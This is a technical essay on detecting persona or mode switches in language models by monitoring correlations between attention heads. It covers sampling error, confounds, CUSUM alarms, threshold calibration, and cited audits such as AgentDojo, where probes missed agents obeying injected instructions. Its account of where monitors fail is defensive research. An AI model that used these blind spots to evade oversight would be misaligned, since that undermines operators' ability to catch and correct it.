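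A hidden Markov model can combine all the stretches of text that it assigns to the same state, including those from earlier conversations. Laumann and colleagues note that such models avoid the inflated sampling error of sliding windows. A monitor could therefore estimate the correlations in each familiar mode quite precisely. It would still have to infer which mode the latest tokens belong to, and its inferences would be overconfident if it treated those tokens as independent.

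One way to handle this is *prewhitening*, which removes the part of each value that earlier values predict. In the simplest case, both series have autocorrelation of 0.9 and the unpredictable parts of their new values correlate at 0.3, so the series also correlate at 0.3. If the researcher subtracts 0.9 times the previous value from each new one, 256 tokens provide 255 independent observations. The interval around a measured 0.3 then narrows from (−0.09, 0.61) to (0.18, 0.41). The effective sample size of 27 therefore applies to the ordinary correlation, and a better model of the series can give a more precise estimate from the same text.

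The gain from prewhitening depends on the slow and fast parts of the activity having the same correlation. Afyouni and colleagues note that prewhitening weakens slow fluctuations and amplifies fast ones, which suits resting brain scans poorly because researchers are mainly interested in the slow ones. It may suit mode detection poorly for the same reason. Lubana and colleagues trained a tool to split each activation into a part predictable from earlier context and a new part. In dialogues, the predictable part clearly separated the roles of user and assistant. If information about personas also lies mainly in that part, prewhitening could make the estimate more precise while removing the relation that a detector needs.

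### Rerunning the model

Measurements of a language model's connectivity are subject to sampling error, even though its activations can be recorded almost exactly. A researcher can replay a transcript and recover the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The recordings are also free of disturbances like head movement and breathing, which can change a brain's measured connectivity.

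The researcher can compute the correlation over a particular 256 tokens exactly, but may not know whether it represents the mode, because the model could have written many other texts in the same mode, each with a somewhat different correlation. Replaying the same transcript 100 times gives the same result each time, so averaging the runs adds no information.

New text does add information. A monitor could make ten copies of the conversation and let each continue for 256 tokens with different random word choices. If the continuations were independent apart from their shared beginning, they would provide about 270 effective observations instead of 27. Run in parallel, the copies would take little more time than one continuation, but ten times as much computation. They would show how the model might behave next, and some could switch modes while others did not. They could also miss a brief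 mode that had already ended. For an agent, the monitor would have to simulate tool results so that the copies could not take real actions, such as deleting files.

Replaying the same text is more useful in an experiment that changes the model's internal state. In the steering test proposed earlier, both runs process identical tokens, so much of the variation caused by the text cancels when the researcher compares their correlations. The test could therefore detect a much smaller effect of persona on connectivity than a comparison of two different texts could. A monitor on a live conversation has no matching run in the other mode, so it could not cancel the variation this way.

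## Real connectivity changes that are not mode switches

Connectivity can change by far more than sampling error would explain even when the model's mode stays the same. If a user pastes a long error log into a conversation, the attention heads have different text to process, and the correlations between them may really change. The model's persona and goal do not, so an alarm would be false even if its statistics were sound. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem, and most of the confounds they suspect have a counterpart in a language model.

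### What changes connectivity during a brain scan

Head movements of less than a millimetre can bias correlations throughout the brain, according to Laumann and colleagues. Breathing can do the same, because it changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Both can vary over short periods, which makes them look like changing connectivity. They also differ between groups. Many psychiatric patients, for example, move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, so researchers comparing the two groups can mistake movement for a feature of the illness.

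Drowsiness is a real change in the brain, but researchers are rarely looking for it. With their eyes closed, a third of supposedly awake people enter the first stage of sleep within three minutes of starting a resting scan. In the survey by Laumann and colleagues, 46 percent of studies scanned people with closed eyes, and only 8 percent monitored alertness. Lurie and colleagues, whose review brought together researchers with opposing views, leave open how much changing connectivity reflects arousal and thought and how much it reflects movement, heartbeat and breathing.

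Measured connectivity also rises during a scan. *Brain-wide functional connectivity artifactually inflates throughout functional magnetic resonance imaging scans* (2024) traces the rise to slow oscillations in blood flow, which grow stronger during the scan, probably because people become less alert. Standard cleaning methods do not remove this rise. A researcher who compared the start of a scan with its end could therefore report an increase in connectivity that nerve cells did not cause.

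Someone running a language model can log every token, its position and the settings in use, whereas neuroscientists often have no record of the factors they would need to correct for.

### The share of connectivity that depends on the task

Even in carefully cleaned data, a brain's connectivity depends only modestly on what the person is doing. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) analysed scans of nine people over ten sessions each, at rest and during four tasks. It correlated activity between 333 regions and estimated how much of the variance in each connection came from the person, the task and the session.

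| Source of variance | Average share per connection |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 50% |
| Effect of the task, common to everyone | 5% |
| Effect of the task, specific to the person | 9% |
| Effect of the session, common to everyone | 0.3% |
| Effect of the session, specific to the person | 2% |

Mood seems to matter even less. In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect*, mood explained none of the variance or less than 3 percent.

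The 5 percent figure may understate how much a mode detector could use. Differences between people correspond to differences between models, which don't matter to an operator who monitors a single model. That operator could also use effects specific to the model, which correspond to the 9 percent, in addition to the 5 percent. When Gratton and colleagues compared whole connectivity matrices, two matrices from the same person were more alike if they also came from the same task. The shared task added about half as much similarity as the shared person did. Across different people, a shared task added almost nothing. If language models behave similarly, a detector would have to learn each model's modes separately.

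However, Gratton and colleagues pooled five sessions for each estimate in their main analysis. An estimate from a short window of text has much more sampling error, so the mode would account for a smaller share of its variance.

A large stable background also hides the effect of the task. When Gratton and colleagues subtracted each person's resting connectivity from their task connectivity, the similarity between different people fell by 86 percent, but the person-specific effect of the task largely survived. Language models have a stable background too, since Zheng and colleagues found very similar average matrices for different subjects. A monitor should subtract the model's usual connectivity before looking for a change.

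Gratton and colleagues also mapped how active each region was. These maps depended more on the task and less on the person than connectivity did, and the researchers concluded that activity is better for tracking what someone is currently doing. Rasero (2024), however, compared two tasks with similar demands and found nearly identical patterns of activity but different patterns of connectivity. A mode switch could likewise change connectivity while barely changing activity, but a researcher would have to show that it does.

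Laumann and colleagues suggest that changing connectivity is better suited to processes that last for minutes or more, such as arousal, mood and broad modes of thought, than to passing thoughts. A persona that lasts for thousands of tokens resembles these slower processes, which modestly favours the detector.

### A change in level that looks like a correlation

Suppose two channels are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, both before and after a switch. The switch raises both their means by 2. In a window centred on the switch, both channels are mostly low in the first half and mostly high in the second, so they appear correlated.

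If a share *p* of the window lies after the switch and the means rise by *d* standard deviations, the rise adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance of each channel and the same amount to their covariance. The expected correlation is about

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1+p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With *p* = 1/2 and *d* = 2, the rise adds 1, so the correlation is 1/2. If one mean rises and the other falls, the correlation is −1/2.

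| Share of the window after the switch | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 1 standard deviation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Means rise by 2 standard deviations | 0 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Means rise by 3 standard deviations | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0 |

An alarm here would come from the change in level, which a probe would detect much sooner than a correlation would. With independent tokens and known means, each new token adds an average of *d*²/2 per channel to the log odds of a switch. Two channels with *d* = 2 would together add 4 per token, so about two tokens would overturn odds of 1,000 to 1 against a switch. A correlation computed over the last 256 tokens would need about 24 new tokens to reach 0.25, which is four standard errors above zero.

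Brain researchers know this problem from task experiments. *Measuring functional connectivity using MEG*, a paper on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, warns that a task can produce a correlation between separate regions by changing their activity at the same time. Laumann and colleagues say researchers must remove the response evoked by the task before estimating how the task changes connectivity, but Gratton and colleagues obtained similar results with and without this correction.

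The table suggests that the artifact can be recognised by how long it lasts. A correlation caused by a change in level disappears once the window has passed the switch, while a lasting change in connectivity remains. But this test requires waiting a whole window. A faster check is to estimate separate means before and after the suspected switch, subtract them, and correlate what is left. In the example, the correlation would fall to about zero. However, this check needs enough tokens after the switch to estimate the new mean, and choosing the switch point that best fits the data also removes a little of the real variation.

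### Shared input from the residual stream

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so they can fluctuate together even if none of them influences another. If each of two heads combines a shared signal of variance *s*² with independent activity of variance *u*², their correlation is *s*²/(*s*² + *u*²). Suppose *u*² is 1 and *s*² grows from 0.25 to 1.5 because the text starts alternating between prose and code. The correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the same happens in every other pair that shares the signal.

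Li and colleagues consider this shared input the dominant artifact in correlations between heads. The partial version of their measure corrects for the length of the residual stream. For two heads *x* and *y* and a shared signal *z*, the *partial correlation* is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The correction uses the length of the residual stream at layer 0, before any head has added to it. At that point, the stream mainly reflects which token the model is reading. The correction therefore can't remove the shared input that heads receive from earlier layers, which may be why the heads within each layer remained strongly correlated.

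Measuring the stream's length at a later layer would capture more of the shared input but could create a new artifact. Suppose two unrelated heads both add to the stream, and each correlates at 0.5 with the stream's length afterwards. The formula then gives a corrected correlation between the heads of (0 − 0.25)/0.75, or −0.33. For two heads in the same layer, measuring the stream's length as it enters that layer, before either head has written to it at the current token, avoids this. For heads in different layers, the stream entering the later layer already contains the earlier head's output, so the correction could remove a real influence of one head on the other.

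### The dispute over global signal regression

Li and colleagues compare their correction to *global signal regression*, in which brain researchers average the signal over all regions and subtract the part of each region's signal that the average predicts. The remaining signals add up to zero at every moment, so whenever some regions are above their average, others must be below theirs. In 2009, Kevin Murphy and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether the method introduces "anti-correlated networks". Michael Fox and colleagues argued the same year that the method does not fully explain the negative correlations.

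Global signal regression can create negative correlations between unrelated groups of heads. Suppose half the heads in a model share one signal, the other half share a second, unrelated signal, and each head also has independent activity with the same variance as its group's signal. The correlation is 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. With many heads, global signal regression changes these values to about 0.33 and −0.33.

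Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero before grouping heads, partly to avoid this artifact. That is reasonable for finding groups, but a mode detector might need the negative values, for example to track the expected reversal between harmfulness and preference under the "evil" persona.

The method is disputed, but *Evaluation of denoising strategies* found it among the most effective ways to clean task scans, although it did little about movement artifacts that depend on the distance between brain regions. Only discarding the affected images substantially reduced those artifacts, and doing so made the brain's networks much harder to identify.

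The correction could also remove the mode itself, which is a more serious problem for a mode detector. Laumann and colleagues cite work in which global signal regression was the most effective way to remove differences in connectivity between drowsy and alert people. That helps researchers who regard drowsiness as a nuisance, but it would remove the evidence needed to detect drowsiness. A persona could likewise act through the signal that all heads share. If a new persona, rather than a change in the text, had caused the rise from 0.2 to 0.6, removing the shared signal completely would leave a correlation of zero in both modes.

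Researchers should therefore test the detector with and without the correction, and keep the shared signal as a separate first-order measurement. If connectivity distinguishes the modes only without the correction, and the shared signal alone distinguishes them just as well, the half-million correlations are unnecessary.

### Punctuation and extreme activations

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that extreme activations occur almost exclusively on the first token and on delimiters such as periods and newlines. In seven models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced such a spike when placed first. The same few entries of the residual stream spike together, in nearly fixed proportions.

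One such token can make two otherwise unrelated entries correlate strongly across a whole window. If a model moves from long paragraphs to code or bulleted lists, newlines become more frequent and more windows contain spikes, so connectivity could appear to change with the layout.

Spikes affect correlations between heads less, because the model rescales the residual stream before the heads read it. But Sun and colleagues show that the rescaling also makes the input nearly the same at every spike token. The heads' responses at those tokens therefore depend little on the surrounding text, and their correlations can still change with the punctuation.

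The simplest control is to leave out the first token and any delimiters that spike. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single entry in the input to one layer determines whether a spike appears, so a monitor could use that value to flag tokens to exclude. Some models will need this control more than others. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text about as well as it did without the step.

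### Position and context length

An attention head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and averages over more tokens tend to vary less. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) shows that the variance of attention outputs across texts falls as the texts get longer, including in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. If a head's independent activity shrinks faster than the signal it shares with other heads, connectivity rises just because the text is longer. For instance, if the shared variance *s*² stays at 1 while the independent variance *u*² falls from 3 to 1, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

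This resembles the rise during brain scans. Over a long conversation it would look like gradual drift, but it could look like a switch at a compaction, when a coding tool suddenly shortens the context. The compactions that Ding and colleagues studied would make a good test because the model's manner hardly changed at them. A detector that fired there would be responding to the length or wording of the context. To control for position, a monitor can compare each window with windows at the same position in other conversations.

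### Topic, language and format

A new topic can produce a lasting change at an identifiable point, just as a mode switch would. Features that persist over a stretch of text, such as its topic, account for much of the autocorrelation that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured. The tool that Lubana and colleagues built to separate slow from fast information also divided stories into events. If the slow part of the activations changes with each new scene, a detector could raise an alarm every time.

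To separate the effects of topic and mode, researchers need some conversations in which only the topic changes, some in which only the mode changes, and some in which both change. A useful detector would respond to changes of mode in every topic, but not to changes of topic within a mode. The same design works for a switch from prose to code or from English to another language. The same content can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a 256-token window may cover less text after a change of language. Researchers can check this by running the model on translations of the same conversation.

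### Chat markers and tool output

Chat software inserts special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and an agent's tools can return thousands of tokens that the model didn't write. When an agent begins to use tools, the context window suddenly fills with both kinds of text, and connectivity may change because the model is now reading logs and file listings. A monitor can reduce the problem by computing correlations only over tokens that the model wrote, with separate baselines for reasoning, replies and tool calls. But what the model writes still depends on the tool output it has just read, so test conversations should include large tool outputs that arrive while the mode stays the same.

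### Repetition and sampling temperature

If a model gets stuck repeating the same ten tokens and its activations repeat too, a 256-token window contains only ten distinct samples. The correlation between two unrelated heads then has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with 0.06 for 256 independent tokens. A longer window would not help, and the chance correlations would last as long as the loop, so they could look like a new and very stable state. Counting repeated phrases would reveal the cause. But repetition can also be part of a mode, as when two copies of Claude Opus 4 ended up exchanging symbols, so researchers should keep repetitive text and test whether connectivity detects modes better than the phrase count does.

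*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It affects activations only through the tokens the model picks, so replaying the same text at a different temperature gives the same activations. But a higher temperature makes the text more erratic, which can change any measure computed from it. In Ugail and Howard's GPT-2 experiment, very random word choice lowered the index. An operator who changes the temperature during a run should compare the new text only with baselines at the new setting.

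### The same passage after two histories

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations at once by having the model read the same passage after conversations in two different modes. They would generate many conversations in mode A and many in mode B, with similar topics, formats and lengths, and confirm each mode by questioning a copy. They would then add the same passage of several hundred tokens to the end of every conversation and compute connectivity over that passage alone. Its words, punctuation and position would be the same in every run.

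Different histories will change connectivity somewhat even within one mode, so the comparison needs a baseline. If *C<sub>h</sub>* is the connectivity matrix on the passage after history *h*, a suitable measure is

$$\Delta = \overline{\lVert C_a - C_b\rVert} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\lVert C_a - C_{a'}\rVert}+\overline{\lVert C_b - C_{b'}\rVert}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of histories. The first term compares histories in different modes, and the terms in brackets compare different histories in the same mode. Comparing a matrix with itself would inflate *Δ*, so the averages should exclude those pairs. To test whether *Δ* is larger than expected by chance, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the mode labels among the histories and recompute *Δ* each time.

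Using identical words also makes the comparison more precise. If each correlation has a standard error of 0.19, the difference between the correlations for two unrelated texts has a standard error of about 0.27. If the errors in the two runs correlate at 0.9 because the passage is the same, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.08.

| Result on the shared passage | Most likely explanation |
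|---|---|
| Connectivity differs more between modes than within them | The mode changes connectivity, or something else does that differs between the two sets of histories |
| Connectivity differs as much within modes as between them | The earlier text matters, but the mode has no clear effect of its own |
| Only the level of activity differs between modes | The change is first-order in these components, and a probe is the better tool |
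| Neither differs between modes | The mode does not affect these components on this passage, or the passage has ended the mode |

Researchers should use several passages, including some on subjects that the mode is likely to affect. A neutral passage about sound in a vacuum might show no difference between two modes that differ sharply on consciousness. In the closest existing experiment, which was first-order, Lampinen and colleagues found that the factuality direction reversed only on questions related to the conversation.

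Their experiments with fiction suggest a control for the content of the history. The representations hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious, but still much less than after the consciousness conversation. A connectivity experiment could use a story like the second one to give the model a history on the same subject without putting it in the role. If the story changed connectivity as much as the role did, the subject would be the more likely cause.

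The design can't fully separate the mode from the history, because the heads still attend to the earlier conversation while the model processes the passage. Blocking that access would not help, because it would also cut off the mode. Researchers can vary the histories widely and check whether the mode's effect holds across all. They can also add the steering test, in which only the model's internal state differs.

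The model also reads the passage instead of writing it, so the comparison would miss the effect of a mode that changes connectivity mainly when the model chooses its own words. Reading the passage may even change the mode, a risk that Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge for their own questions, so researchers should question each copy again afterwards. Because the design compares modes that are already established, a positive result would not show how soon connectivity changes after a switch.

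## Turning a score into a runtime alarm

An operator with a score for every token still needs a rule for when to act on it. The fourth step in the case for a detector depends on this rule, because a connectivity alarm has to detect switches that simpler signals miss, or detect them sooner, with tolerably few false alarms. Statisticians call this problem *online change-point detection*, which means deciding after each token whether a change has already happened, without seeing later tokens.

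### The cumulative-sum rule

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single token's score passes a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that this ignores all earlier observations, which is costly when the change is small. The *cumulative-sum rule*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. If *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> are the probability distributions of an observation *x<sub>t</sub>* in the old and new modes, the rule is

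$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell_t),\qquad \ell_t=\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)},\qquad W_0=0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum *W<sub>t</sub>* reaches a threshold *h*. *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the evidence from one token, measured in *nats*, and 2.3 nats multiply the odds of a switch by ten. In the old mode the evidence is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, but after a switch the sum climbs. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long stretch without a switch doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence would first have to cancel.

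A connectivity detector can use this rule without any window. Suppose the components' standardised activities *z<sub>t</sub>* are normally distributed with the same averages in both modes, and only their covariance matrix changes, from Σ<sub>0</sub> to Σ<sub>1</sub>. Then

$$\ell_t=\tfrac12\,z_t^{\mathsf T}\left(\Sigma_0^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1}\right)z_t+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma_1}$$

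This is still a second-order signal, but it gives one number per token.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with random noise whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but would also cause a false alarm at observation 112.

Operators usually set the threshold from the *average run length*, the mean number of observations before a false alarm. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, a threshold of ln *γ* guarantees an average run length of at least *γ*. The delay is then approximately

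$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

where *D* is the average evidence per token after the switch. When false alarms are rare, no other rule with the same run length does noticeably better in the worst case.

If an operator accepts one false alarm per million tokens and each token after the switch provides 0.05 nats of evidence, the delay is ln(10<sup>6</sup>)/0.05, or about 276 tokens. Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms would only halve the delay, to 138 tokens. Doubling the evidence per token would also halve it, without adding false alarms, so improving the score helps more than loosening the threshold.

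| What changes at the switch | Evidence per token | Delay at one false alarm per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.05 nats | 276 tokens |
| One correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.12 nats | 116 tokens |
| Two channels' averages rise by 2 standard deviations | 4 nats | 4 tokens |

These figures assume that tokens are independent and that the monitor has an exact model of both modes. To stop a 12-token command before it ends, the monitor would need about 1.15 nats per token. Ten pairs of heads whose correlations all rose from 0.2 to 0.6 would be enough, if each pair contributed separate evidence.

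### Overlapping windows and autocorrelation

The run-length guarantee fails if the monitor counts the same evidence more than once. Feeding sliding-window correlations into CUSUM would cause this, since two 256-token windows one token apart share 255 tokens. A chance fluctuation would stay in the window for 256 updates, and CUSUM would add it each time.

The formula for single tokens avoids the overlap but not the autocorrelation. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, cite several studies in which rules designed for independent data led to "seriously misleading conclusions" on autocorrelated data. A standard random-walk approximation shows how large the error can be. If the evidence averages −*μ* per token in the old mode, and its variance over long stretches is *v* per token, the average run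 length is about

$$\frac{v}{2\mu^2}\left[e^{2\mu h/v}-1-\frac{2\mu h}{v}\right]$$

In the example, *μ* is about 0.05 and *v* about 0.1, so a threshold of 13.8 gives a run length of about 20 million tokens, well above the guaranteed minimum of one million. If every series has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, the product of two activities has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.81. This multiplies *v* by 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, and reduces the run length to about 350 tokens. Raising the threshold until false alarms are a million tokens apart would increase the delay from 276 tokens to about 1,600.

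A better remedy is to calculate the evidence in each token given the tokens before it. Polunchenko and Raghavan simulated this for a single series in which each value depends on the previous one, and CUSUM's delay stayed close to the best possible. But they assumed the observer knows how strong the dependence is before and after the change, and nobody knows this for a language model's modes.

Li and Li (2019), in *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks*, developed a rule for detecting changes in covariance and tried it on a resting brain scan. The rule estimates from a training sample how many steps the dependence lasts, and it has a formula for the average run length. Two of its assumptions are doubtful for attention heads. It requires the dependence to vanish completely after a fixed number of steps, but autocorrelation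 in text fades slowly. It also excludes strong correlation between every pair of series, which the residual stream could produce by giving all the heads a shared signal.

*A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (Bao, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) describes online monitoring of many covariances as still relatively little studied. Its detection rule assumes independent observations and needs a baseline with more observations than series. For 1,024 heads with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the baseline would need roughly 10,000 tokens of text in a known mode.

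### What an operator can guarantee

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the usual guarantees do not transfer directly to conversations. Many require *exchangeability*, meaning that the observations are equally probable in any order, but in a conversation users respond to earlier answers and tool results shape later ones. Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of a score given everything before it. Such a rule can control false alarms relative to a reference regime, but only as well as the operator has modelled that regime. After an alarm, the operator may have to replace the old calibration. Xie would also start with the visible record and treat internal representations as "optional refinements", partly because many operators can't access them.

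A newer family of rules needs no formula for the two distributions. *E-detectors* (2022) introduced the approach, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a game. Before each observation, the monitor bets part of its wealth that the observation will differ from the old ones in a particular way. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the monitor can't expect to profit. Raising an alarm when its total wealth reaches 1/*α* guarantees an average run length of at least 1/*α*. The monitor can keep revising what it bets on, which would help if nobody knew in advance which correlations a new mode would alter.

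Zhou and colleagues estimate the old distribution from a calibration set, and in their experiments as few as 30 examples were enough to control false alarms well. However, they assume independent observations. An operator could treat each conversation as one observation, but the rule would then detect a change across many conversations, not a switch within one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) handles a simple kind of dependence, in which a sequence moves between two visible states, but activations are far more complicated.

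Dependence within a conversation matters much less if the operator calibrates on whole conversations, because each conversation counts once, however similar its neighbouring tokens are. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose a threshold according to how many safe conversations would cross it at any point. To keep the expected false alarm rate at or below 1 percent with 999 safe conversations, they would allow at most nine to trigger an alarm. The calibration conversations must still be exchangeable with future ones.

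On mathematics problems and attempts to provoke harmful answers, this simple method caught about as many failures as more elaborate sequential tests, and it caught them earlier. It flagged wrong mathematics solutions about halfway through. An operator could calibrate CUSUM the same way, by recording the highest value of *W<sub>t</sub>* in each conversation with a steady mode. CUSUM would still combine evidence over many tokens, and its false-alarm rate would no longer depend on a formula that assumes independent tokens.

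### A worked case: the start of a hallucination

The nearest published test of such an alarm is *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), which uses RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported passages. It treats each token as either faithful or hallucinated and models the sequence as a first-order Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chance that the next token is hallucinated is 0.004 after a faithful token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one, so a hallucination lasts about 11 tokens on average. Chains with longer memory fitted only slightly better, by about 0.3 percent for each extra step up to four, although the gains had not begun to shrink.

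The detectors read 33 features per token, taken from the text and the model's word probabilities, with no internal activations. Itkin estimates that these features carry about 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the minimum delay is ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
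|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays alone make the recurrent network look better than it is, because it caught fewer onsets than the nonlinear classifier and may have caught the easier ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes about two-thirds of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier to a better score for each token, and about a quarter to adding up evidence.

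A false alarm every 100 tokens is also far too many for most uses. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so this is nearly one false alarm per answer. In 1,000 faithful tokens, the detector would catch one of about four onsets and raise ten false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right. At one false alarm per million tokens, the recurrent network's score, which carries 0.78 nats per token, would need at least 18 tokens to detect an onset by the same formula, and most hallucinations would be over by then.

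The results also show that the delay formulas are unreliable for autocorrelated scores. The network's score had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.94. The formula for independent tokens predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the usual correction for dependence predicted about 126. The measured delay of 11.5 tokens fell between the two because the detector usually fired before the score had time to vary much. The delay of 1,600 tokens calculated above could be too high for the same reason, so researchers should measure delays directly.

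Modes last longer than hallucinations, so a detector has more time. But Itkin had human labels for the start of each hallucination, and no comparable labels exist for mode switches.

### Why a high ranking score is not enough

Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose a single threshold, usually one that keeps false alarms rare.

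*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited activation monitors in four settings and found that monitors with a high AUC could still detect poorly. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which used both activations and text, had an AUC of 0.957. It caught 64 percent of these requests when its threshold was set to allow at most 5 percent false alarms. A similar monitor that predicted refusals had an AUC of 0.935 and caught 72 percent.

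The worst failure was in AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A probe on average activations distinguished attempts in which the agent obeyed the attacker from other attempts with an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5 percent threshold it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an attempt in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 of these cases and so labels the test as having too little data, but even if the probe had detected two additional cases, it would have caught only 2 of 40.

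In another experiment, Gao trained a refusal probe for low false-alarm rates. It was a better alarm than the original probe despite having a lower AUC, 0.918 compared with 0.934. At the 10 percent threshold, it caught 81 percent of refusals, compared with 78 percent for the original, and raised fewer false alarms.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one opportunity for an alarm. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 percent. Gao recommends counting each thing an alarm would interrupt, such as a task or a request, as one opportunity. For a mode detector, this would normally be a conversation or an agent run. If false alarms are a million tokens apart on average, a run of 100,000 tokens has about a 10 percent chance of containing one. Reducing that chance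 to 1 percent would require an average of ten million tokens between false alarms, which would increase the delay in the earlier example from 276 to 322 tokens.

Calibration then requires many independent runs. Gao's method needs at least 59 clean units to be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5 percent, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. A limit of 1 percent likewise takes 299 clean units, and 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A test with web-browsing agents had only 23 clean units, so the method set no threshold. Long agent runs are expensive, and each counts as a single unit even if it contains thousands of tokens.

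### Thresholds in new settings

Even a well-calibrated threshold may not work as intended on new tasks. In AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow a 10 percent false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 to 20 percent on new tasks. For the activation probe, Gao calculates that an excess this large would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. False-alarm rates can also vary between types of task. A text-based monitor had a rate of 2.7 percent overall but 14.3 percent on tasks that used the messaging service Slack.

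Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a similar problem between models. A CUSUM threshold set on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy caused no alarms in 12 of that model's dialogues of constant difficulty, but it caused alarms in three of 12 such dialogues with Llama-3 70B. A connectivity threshold would probably transfer even less well, because two models may not have the same number of heads, let alone the same correlations between them. Operators should therefore recalibrate for each model and each main type of task. Attackers can also defeat monitors that read activations, and a false-alarm guarantee doesn't protect against that.

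Some conversations have no clean reference period. Şenol had models keep track of changing quantities, such as a budget, over 100 turns. Models that saw the whole conversation answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly at the start but only about 10 percent after turn 20, even when the questions stayed equally hard. The decline began before any detector could have learned a baseline. A persona that has already shifted at the first step causes the same problem, so a monitor should learn its baseline from other conversations.

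Şenol also simulated how large a drop in accuracy must be for the detectors to find it. In a single dialogue, they reached an 80 percent detection rate within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 0.5. Pooling 18 dialogues at each turn reduced the required drop to 0.1. Pooling works when a change reaches all the dialogues at the same turn, as a faulty software update might. Mode switches that happen at a different point in every conversation would mostly average out.

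### When switches are rare

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a switch, and a detector catches 90 percent of switches and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 contain a switch and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct.

| Conversations with a switch | Correct alarms with 1% false alarms | Correct alarms with 0.1% false alarms |
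|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

Catching every switch would raise the 8 percent only to 9, so reducing false alarms matters much more. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Ding and colleagues found that persona drift was common in long coding sessions, though it varied widely between models. An unrequested change of goal could be much rarer.

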